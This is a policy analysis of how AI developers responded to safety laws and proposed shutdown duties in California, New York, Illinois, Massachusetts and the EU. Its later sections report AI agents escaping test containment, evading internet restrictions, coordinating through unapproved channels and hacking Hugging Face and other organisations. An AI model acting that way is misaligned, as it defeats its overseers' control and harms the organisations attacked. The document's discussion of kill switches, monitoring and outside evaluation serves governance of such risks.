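The rule still helps A and B if C takes less than $6 billion from each. If C takes more, they should oppose the rule, even though they are as worried about accidents as before. They could also ask the government to deal with C. If the government kept C's products away from their customers, A and B would make $7 billion each under the rule, but C would be just as dangerous. If the rule bound C as well, they would make $10 billion each. A company worried about accidents should therefore care more about what C builds than about where C sells it.

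Real developers face something like C. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the three steps of Amodei's plan: Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and authoritarian governments would eventually join. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

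Some people inside the companies made a similar argument before Amodei did. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these workers, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. People caught in a race would ask for this, though many of these workers presumably also have a financial interest because they own shares.

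The payoff table does not explain everything developers have done. Anthropic postponed a major training run in November 2026 even though no rule forced its competitors to do the same. It may have expected them to be cautious too, since the largest companies had endorsed a slower pace in September, or it may have thought the delay would do less damage than an accident.

A binding rule may not end a race either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Boeing was already subject to mandatory safety certification, but competition still undermined it.

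The table also leaves out the money that a slowdown saves. If A and B are spending heavily just to keep level, both would profit from agreeing to spend less, even if accidents were impossible. Customers would get worse products, and the agreement would look like a cartel. This is why the companies' interest in an antitrust exemption is controversial. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would grant legal protection for cooperation on security, but only to companies that agreed to regularly release open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. A developer that wanted only to cooperate on safety would lose less from that condition than one that wanted to protect its sales, though both would worry about competitors copying their work.

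### Do safety proposals protect American companies from open-weight rivals?

This dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta organised a letter urging the administration not to restrict open models. More than 270 companies had signed within two weeks, according to the commentary *Cui Bono* (2026). OpenAI joined after a few days, but Anthropic did not sign.

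In November, Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* argued that American companies were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial advantage. It cited Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told the site that the timing of the calls for a slowdown was "very suspicious".

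The timing looks less suspicious over a longer period. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* is hostile to Amodei's plan but acknowledges that he asked the Senate for testing and audits of AI models in 2023, well before Kimi K3. By 2026 he wanted the government to have more power. He attributed the change to clearer evidence of risk, but competition had also increased since 2023, so the timing fits both explanations.

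Anthropic stands to benefit commercially from some of the policies it asks for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has more to gain from everyone slowing down than one trying to catch up. *Cui Bono* makes a similar point about Amodei's support for restricting chip exports and for stopping competitors from training on the outputs of American models.

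But the letter's signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Y Combinator's startups want cheap models. OpenAI signed even though it sells closed models, as Anthropic does. Dismissing Anthropic's argument because of its commercial interest would mean dismissing Nvidia's too, and it would not settle whether open models are dangerous.

Amodei replied in July that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but do little for safety, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones from startups and universities. He said testing would have to include China to be effective, which is closer to regulating Chinese developers than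 to banning their products. His support for chip controls is harder to interpret, because slowing Chinese developers would reduce both the danger he described and the competition Anthropic faces.

The exemption for less capable models is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to keep startups out. Sacks claimed that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily meet (Fortune, 2026), but most startups would never have to meet these rules. The exemption is less reassuring for open-weight developers near the frontier. If they really are four months behind, they would cross a fixed capability threshold about four months after the leaders, and would then find the tests harder to pass than developers that host their own models would.

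The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* argues that mandatory testing could severely restrict open models. It might, but an honestly designed test would do the same if open models were more dangerous. A test would be protectionist if it failed open models for risks that it tolerated in closed ones.

Several critics accept that motives can be mixed. Loke thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of their views on safety were "very genuinely held", but he still didn't want them to form a "safety cartel". His objection applies even if every executive is sincere, because people who believe their company is the safest may write rules that suit it.

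### Telling the explanations apart

Executives' sincerity is hard to observe, so it helps to ask which rules a company would support under each motive. A bootlegger in Yandle's sense would support the same rules as any other company trying to raise its rivals' costs.

| Motive | A rule that falls mainly on the company itself | A rule that leaves other laws in place | What happens if the rule becomes more expensive? |
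|---|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Opposes it | May support it, since many overlapping laws are hardest on small rivals | Support lasts only if rivals suffer more |
| Heading off a stricter law | Supports it while the threat lasts | Opposes it, if the aim is to replace those laws | Support ends when the threat looks cheaper |
| Escaping a race | Opposes it unless it also binds the main rivals | Supports it if it binds the main rivals | Support lasts until the cost exceeds the gain from restraint |
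| Believing the rule is right | Supports it | Supports it | Support lasts longest |

Anthropic seems to have accepted a burden itself when it decided to admit outside evaluators. The American Conservative reports that the company agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years for such work. Anthropic took on this expense before any law required its rivals to do the same, though a cynic could say it was setting a standard that poorer companies couldn't afford. Within a day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

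On preemption, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois while asking for a federal transparency standard. A company that mainly wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws would probably not have helped create one, though it might have if the laws were similar enough to work as a national standard or if it hoped they would push Congress to act.

Anthropic's support for regulation has also survived at least one expensive setback. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using its newest models. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics blamed the company's own warnings, and that Anthropic had mentioned risk, regulation or restrictions about eight times as often as OpenAI that year. If Anthropic had been using fear to gain a commercial advantage, it had good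 reason to stop then, yet it asked for mandatory testing in July and a slowdown in September. The ban also gave it a new reason to want formal rules, and Amodei had asked in June for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's persistence is evidence that it wasn't simply trying to profit from fear, but a company that only wanted more predictable treatment might have persisted too.

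## Which safety laws did developers accept when no shutdown duty was attached?

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts proposed new safety bills without a shutdown duty, and the European Union's rules for large AI models began to apply. Several of the biggest developers endorsed these laws or chose not to fight them. But lawmakers had often removed the most demanding duties first, so the companies' agreement means little unless we know which duties remained.

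### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it approaches catastrophic risk, and must follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The law sets no standard that the framework has to meet, but the state can penalise a developer for not following its own framework.

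For a few weeks the bill also mentioned shutdown. In July 2025 Wiener agreed that developers should disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they owned and controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July text, stressed that this only required disclosure. A developer could have complied by disclosing that it had no way to shut its model down.

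By September even the disclosure requirement had been removed, and developers only had to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether anyone objected to the shutdown clause in particular. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies welcomed a general reduction in the detail required of frameworks, and the clause may have been removed as part of that reduction.

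Wiener made many other cuts, which the committee's September analysis attributed to "opposition concerns":

| | Before the cuts | September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change the definition of a large developer | The Attorney General | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
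| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used in-house | Published | Sent to the state in confidential summaries |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

The change on theft is surprising because SB 53 would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model's weights unless someone was hurt. SB 53's smaller penalty matters less than it seems because, unlike SB 1047's penalties, it does not require harm or an imminent threat. Still, $1 million is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it.

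### Who supported SB 53?

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after Wiener published the cuts. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. It thought a law was still needed because companies might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to compete.

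SB 53 met four of Anthropic's requests that Wiener had refused in 2024, including a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and no whistleblower protection for contractors. It also left out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered to accept. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore good evidence that it would accept a law close to its own proposals, but not that it would accept a much stricter one. Anthropic did ask for somewhat more than it got, including more detail about safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Wiener had just taken a similar power away from the Attorney General.

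OpenAI never took a public position on SB 53, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). But in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules once they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, such as those requiring access to sensitive information. His proposal would have left California with little to enforce.

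California granted a small part of this. The state can let developers follow federal rules on incident reporting instead of its own, if those are at least as strict. OpenAI then said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", as Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports.

This was a change from OpenAI's position in 2024. PYMNTS links it to the collapse of a Republican plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. With no federal law expected soon, persuading California to copy someone else's rules may have looked like the quickest way to get a single standard.

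Meta called SB 53 "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But a month before the signing, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that Meta, OpenAI and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation of AI. Their statements about SB 53 may have been little more than politeness about a law they could no longer stop. Google said less about the bill, but it belonged to the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed it.

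The trade groups were more hostile to SB 53 than the developers were. In August the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Letter to Governor Newsom on AI Legislation* (2025) asked for a veto of SB 53 and four other AI bills. The California Chamber of Commerce had said in 2024 that it would support "something similar" the following year, but it opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. With TechNet and another trade group, it complained that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty.

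The Chamber's coalition also complained that SB 53 regulated small developers too lightly. It pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer could build a powerful model. The working group Newsom set up after the veto had made the same point, so the objection was reasonable. But much of the industry had attacked SB 1047 as a threat to small companies, and now three of its trade groups wanted less leniency for them in a narrower bill. The coalition may have wanted to burden its members' smaller rivals, or it may have been using any argument it could find against SB 53.

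Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill that summer. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, resembled SB 1047 without the shutdown duty. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed, required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" covered the developer's own use of the model as well as its release, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

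The New York bill's sponsors had addressed the trade groups' main complaint about SB 1047, liability for other people's misuse. Harm inflicted by someone else counted against a developer only if the developer had substantially contributed to it and could have foreseen and reasonably prevented it. If liability for misuse had been the industry's only serious objection to safety laws, this bill should have met less opposition.

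The release ban in New York's AI safety bill did not survive negotiations. Governor Kathy Hochul opened them by proposing to replace nearly the whole bill with the wording of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Caitlin Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, and Gounardes accused technology companies and venture capitalists of trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws". Neither account names a developer that asked for the ban to be removed. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it in 2026.

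The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the original text and put a new one in its place:

| | As the legislature passed it | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
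| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent an unreasonable risk | Must match the developer's own framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, but for fewer kinds of incident |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to seek an injunction | Stated in the bill | Not in the section on violations |

The legislators won some concessions. They restored the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15 days. New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" them. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules and charges developers for its costs.

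No large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying its share. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contact details, not the safety of its models.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill required audits when its sponsors introduced it but later dropped them. They were already gone from the text that the legislature passed, so Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is wrong to attribute their removal to the rewrite that followed.

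The new revenue threshold is hard to explain as an attempt by established companies to hurt their rivals. City & State New York points out that the original threshold would have covered developers with large investments but little revenue, as well as Chinese companies that generally earn less. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also reports that Hochul's proposal removed requirements for future foreign models, such as DeepSeek's. An American company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs should have fought to keep those provisions. The rewrite looks more like corrosive capture, if it was capture at all, because it mostly weakened duties that would have bound the leading developers.

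Anthropic supported the law once the release ban was removed. OpenAI also gave it measured support, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site that credits its quotation to a professional association. Neither statement shows what the companies would have done about the original bill.

### Outside checks in Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois's SB 315 restored the audit requirement, mandating annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a summary of American frontier AI laws by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Amodei counted Illinois among the states whose safety laws Anthropic had supported, so at least one frontier developer has accepted an audit requirement in an enacted law.

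This endorsement is more informative than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, because an auditor can contradict the company. But if a developer has promised very little in its safety framework, an auditor can confirm that it kept its promises without finding out whether its models are dangerous.

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models, rather than whether the companies had followed their own procedures.

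Anthropic presumably supported the bill, since it backed audits in Illinois. The disagreement doesn't prove that Google and OpenAI reject outside evaluation, since both had already voluntarily promised some. They may object to how often the evaluations would be required, to another state making its own rules, or to losing the option to stop the evaluations.

Commercial interest could also explain Anthropic's position. It has already agreed to pay for outside evaluation, so a law requiring such evaluation would raise its costs less than those of a rival that wasn't paying for anything similar. A company that wanted to be careful without falling behind would support the same law, so the split between developers doesn't show which motive was stronger.

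### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a better test in one respect, because developers lost the main argument over it. During negotiations in 2023, Google and Microsoft tried to shift the Act's duties onto their customers. Two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, lobbied against binding rules for the models themselves, and France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead.

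The final Act nonetheless requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. By default, these duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Code, according to PYMNTS, and then signed it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

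Companies that signed the safety chapter promised to go ahead with a model only if they judged its systemic risks acceptable. This promise is similar to the release ban that New York abandoned. The main difference is that each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas in New York a court could have decided what was unreasonable.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, a power that neither California nor New York gave to any official. A recall is narrower than a full shutdown because the developer could keep running the model elsewhere, but the Commission makes the decision instead of the developer. Since then the Commission has also been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

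This recall power was already in the Act when developers signed the Code, and it would have applied to them even if they had refused to sign, so they did not exactly consent to it. They accepted it only in the weakest sense, by continuing to sell in Europe and risking a recall rather than giving up the market. It is harder to say whether they would obey an actual recall.

In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI offered the Code as a substitute for California's rules, even though European law was stricter than SB 53 and carried far larger fines. This offer makes more sense if OpenAI wanted to deal with fewer regulators and had already accepted that the European one was unavoidable than if it mainly objected to strict duties.

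### Have companies complied?

Only the Californian and European laws have been in force long enough to provide any evidence about compliance. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later.

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before the law took effect on 1 January. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major developer to do so. The plan covered how the company would evaluate risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and respond to an incident.

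Developers can easily publish a plan, but under SB 53 the state has few ways to discover whether they follow it. Wiener removed the audits and narrowed the whistleblower protections, so officials depend heavily on what the company tells them. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of good behaviour.

SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic warned in its endorsement of the law that companies might "dial back" their safety programmes under competitive pressure. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, and nothing in the law would have prevented it.

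The reporting duty has similar gaps. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access. Since nobody is known to have been injured, SB 53 would have required a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the law did not apply. SB 1047's broader definition of an incident might have covered the episode.

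### Which duties survived?

| Duty | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Survived in California and New York |
| Report serious incidents | Survived, after disputes over deadlines and definitions |
| Submit to outside audits or evaluation | Removed in California and New York, enacted in Illinois, disputed in Massachusetts |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Removed in New York; in the EU's Code, developers set their own criteria |
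| Pay large penalties | Cut by nine-tenths in California and New York, kept in the EU |
| Disclose whether a model can be shut down | Removed in California |

Developers accepted duties to describe their practices, but the industry put up more resistance to letting someone else decide whether those practices were good enough, through an audit, a court ruling on unreasonable risk or a penalty large enough to matter. Cost alone does not explain this. A release ban costs nothing to a developer whose models are safe, unless a court wrongly finds them unsafe, whereas writing a framework and reporting on every new model always takes work.

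Anthropic is a partial exception, since it has supported outside audits in law as well as in its own policy. The trade groups are an exception in the other direction, because they kept objecting to SB 53 after it had lost most of its stronger duties. This suggests that a developer's position can differ widely from its trade group's.

None of this directly tests whether developers would accept a shutdown duty. The disclosure clause in SB 53 was the nearest any of these state laws came to one, and legislators removed it without a recorded dispute. A company that hosts its own models could have complied by writing one sentence, so the removal is better evidence of how readily legislators trimmed the bill than of what developers could tolerate. The Commission's power to recall a model is a better comparison. It is more intrusive than SB 1047's shutdown duty because a regulator can use it against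 the developer's wishes, yet the leading American developers have continued to sell their models in Europe.

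## How did developers respond when a shutdown duty was proposed again?

The shutdown duty returned to political debate after an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot", in an article quoted by Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). It conceded that capable agents could now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. Hugging Face had itself publicly criticised SB 1047, according to Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (2025).

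Anthropic admitted the same month that its models had also escaped from tests and broken into three organisations. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the hacks captivated the public, and that an Anthropic researcher caused a panic in September by resigning with a warning that AI could "kill all humans". By November, a series of outages was also making it hard for people to catch flights, send emails and log into their bank accounts. Federal officials blamed separate technical failures, but Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) found that the public worried AI was involved. If the officials were right, some of the pressure for AI rules came from events unrelated to AI.

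### OpenAI asks California for a stricter law

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It compared this to trying to win the Space Race under state rules that impeded the transistor industry. A year later, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the disclosure law on which it had never taken a public position.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes two amendments that OpenAI wanted. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to bypass another company's security and access its confidential information. They would also have to improve their own security to stop models from getting around internal controls. Engadget calls this a "surprising 180" and says that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB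 1047.

Neither of the amendments OpenAI requested was a shutdown duty. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, connected the request to OpenAI's own accidents. The wording of the first amendment supports this, because it describes almost exactly what the agents had done to Hugging Face.

On 28 August, OpenAI (2026) also told Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. Child safety is a different subject from shutdown duties, but the letter shows that OpenAI no longer objected in principle to California regulating AI.

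### Newsom's executive order

Newsom told Politico in mid-September that he had been working on a response since the Hugging Face attack. He was talking to legislators, safety advocates and AI company representatives, according to California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026), which republished the interview. He also said the Trump administration's inaction had spurred him on.

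On 18 September he signed an order giving the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. This was the agency that would have inherited most of the regulator's powers under SB 1047. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked it to consider the feasibility and likely effectiveness of at least four requirements:

- Large developers would have independent verification organisations, private bodies certified by the state to assess AI systems, working inside their labs.
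- Their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments would need independent verification.
- They would build a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a verification organisation would keep checking that it worked.
- They would report more incidents in which they lost control of a model, including the kinds they had recently disclosed.

The order did not require anyone to build a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out. It also depended on verification organisations that the state had not yet certified. Newsom had signed SB 813, the law that allows for them, only that month, and gave the agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. Even if the legislature had passed the kill-switch requirement immediately, nobody would have been qualified to check the switches for months.

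Some critics thought the order was less demanding than SB 1047. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, noted that SB 1047 required safeguards before training began, according to UA.News' *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*. But outsiders would have continually checked the order's kill switch, while SB 1047 provided for one audit a year. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought Newsom was showing concern about AI but did not intend radical restrictions, and linked the order to voters' growing worries about safety, data centres and jobs.

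Jackson reported that the June 2025 study by Newsom's earlier experts did not mention a kill switch. On 23 September, Newsom named four new advisers: the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former product leader at Google and Twitter (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

### What did Anthropic and OpenAI propose?

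Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 15 October, and OpenAI did so on 20 October. Both companies supported outside evaluation of their models and wanted developers to report more incidents, such as a model bypassing its safeguards or acting beyond its permissions. They disagreed about who should stop a dangerous model.

Anthropic wanted the Attorney General to be able to ask a court to suspend a model temporarily. According to a Russian-language comparison of the two letters, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, the court could stop a company from releasing the model, using it in-house or developing it further. The Attorney General would first need an independent review confirming a risk of catastrophic harm. The evaluators would have access to the developer's strongest models and internal information. To keep them independent of the developer, a state-managed fund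 would pay them.

Anthropic also proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would have to cover models that a developer used only internally if they were much more capable than the ones it sold.

But Anthropic opposed a duty to build kill switches for entire models, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. It thought that more targeted measures, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer, would work better. The Russian comparison instead describes "circuit breakers" that could isolate a problem in an agent, a customer's account, a deployment or the whole model. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic was willing to have circuit breakers that could stop an entire model but did not want the law to require them.

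A narrow shutdown does less damage to other customers, so a company may use it sooner. It would help little if the fault were in the model itself, because other agents running on the same model could behave the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated with each other, so disabling one would probably not have stopped the attack.

Anthropic's objection is also surprising given what its co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC in September. He said that most major AI labs could already "pull the plug" on their systems, asked whether the law should require a kill switch that outsiders could verify, and suggested that society might eventually want such rules (Rai, *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*). Clark did not commit Anthropic to supporting them. But if developers already had the switches, the cost of building them cannot have been Anthropic's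 main objection.

OpenAI proposed that the law require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat arose. It avoided the term "kill switch" because no single button would work for every system. Depending on the emergency, a developer might have to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its access to tools or the internet, or suspend a whole service. Cloud providers and companies that deploy models would also have duties, depending on what they controlled. OpenAI noted that developers cannot always switch off independent copies of open-weight models.

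OpenAI also wanted to separate two kinds of outside check. An annual audit would examine whether a company had obeyed the law and its own published rules. Technical evaluators would assess the evidence that a model was safe whenever serious risks appeared in training, testing or internal use. OpenAI asked California to develop common standards for these evaluations with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

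OpenAI was therefore proposing something close to the shutdown duty in SB 1047, the bill it had opposed two years earlier. Like OpenAI's proposal, SB 1047 left the developer to switch off its own model, limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, and gave cloud providers a separate duty. OpenAI's version was stricter in one respect, because it would require developers to use their shutdown capability in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 required them only to have it and describe when they would use it.

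Anthropic had leaned towards supporting SB 1047 in August 2024, but it now opposed a kill-switch duty that resembled one of that bill's main requirements. It remained open to some intervention. In 2024 it had asked the state not to act before harm occurred unless a developer broke its safety plan or catastrophe was imminent, and a court-ordered suspension based on an independent review is close to that exception.

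### What did the November report recommend?

Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It went further than either company had asked. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the report recommended that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

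Unlike SB 1047, it also proposed letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

CalMatters reports further recommendations, several of which would restore duties that legislators had cut or refused to include after the veto:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required | Required, and the developer must demonstrate it |
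| Shutdown ordered by state officials | No | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| Outside checks | Annual audit of compliance | None | Independent testing in training, development and deployment |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who sets the safety standard | Courts, through "reasonable care" | The developer, in its framework | The state |

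Newsweek reports that companies would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. It also says the report described the kill switch as a system with several layers of intervention, not a single switch. The agency and both companies agreed on this description.

The state's shutdown power is much more intrusive than anything in SB 1047. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that it would apply when a system posed an imminent danger and its developer "cannot or will not contain it". That makes it a fallback for when the developer's own shutdown fails. The following table compares it with the other proposals, including a federal bill that Anthropic drafted:

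| Proposal | Who decides to stop the model? | On what evidence? | How fast? | What can the developer contest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer | The conditions in its own safety plan | "Promptly" | Nothing to contest, unless the Attorney General sought an injunction |
| OpenAI's letter to California | The developer, or another company for systems it controls | A threat that calls for emergency action | In time to deal with the emergency | Any later claim that it failed to act |
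| Anthropic's letter to California | A judge, at the Attorney General's request | An independent review confirming a risk of catastrophic harm | After a review and a court decision | The request, before the model stops |
| November report | State officials | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | Immediately | The order, presumably in court and with the model already off |
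| Anthropic's federal draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | After a court decision; an evaluator has 72 hours to report the danger | The request, before the model stops |

OpenAI's plan is fastest when a developer recognises the danger and is willing to act. A company that misjudges the danger or fears losing customers might face legal penalties afterwards, but nobody could force it to shut the system down in the meantime. The November report closes this gap.

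Under Anthropic's plan, a judge would hear both sides before stopping a model that might be worth billions of dollars. This helps protect against mistaken or politically motivated orders, but it is slow if a model is already attacking other systems. Courts can act urgently, and evaluators already working inside a lab could probably finish their review faster than outsiders. Even so, the plan suits a model that looks dangerous before release better than one that has escaped.

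### Who supports the shutdown power?

Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor in January 2027, promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the report sharp and focused on what mattered most, and noted its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers. Newsom's office released this collection of reactions, so the praise doesn't show how much opposition a bill would face.

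Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's progress on issues such as independent evaluation. The statement CalMatters quotes does not mention the state's power to order a shutdown. That power is broader than the court-approved one Anthropic had requested a month earlier.

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators could not introduce bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, which left them little more than two weeks. The shutdown duty was still a proposal at the end of November, so nobody could yet say whether a developer would comply with it.

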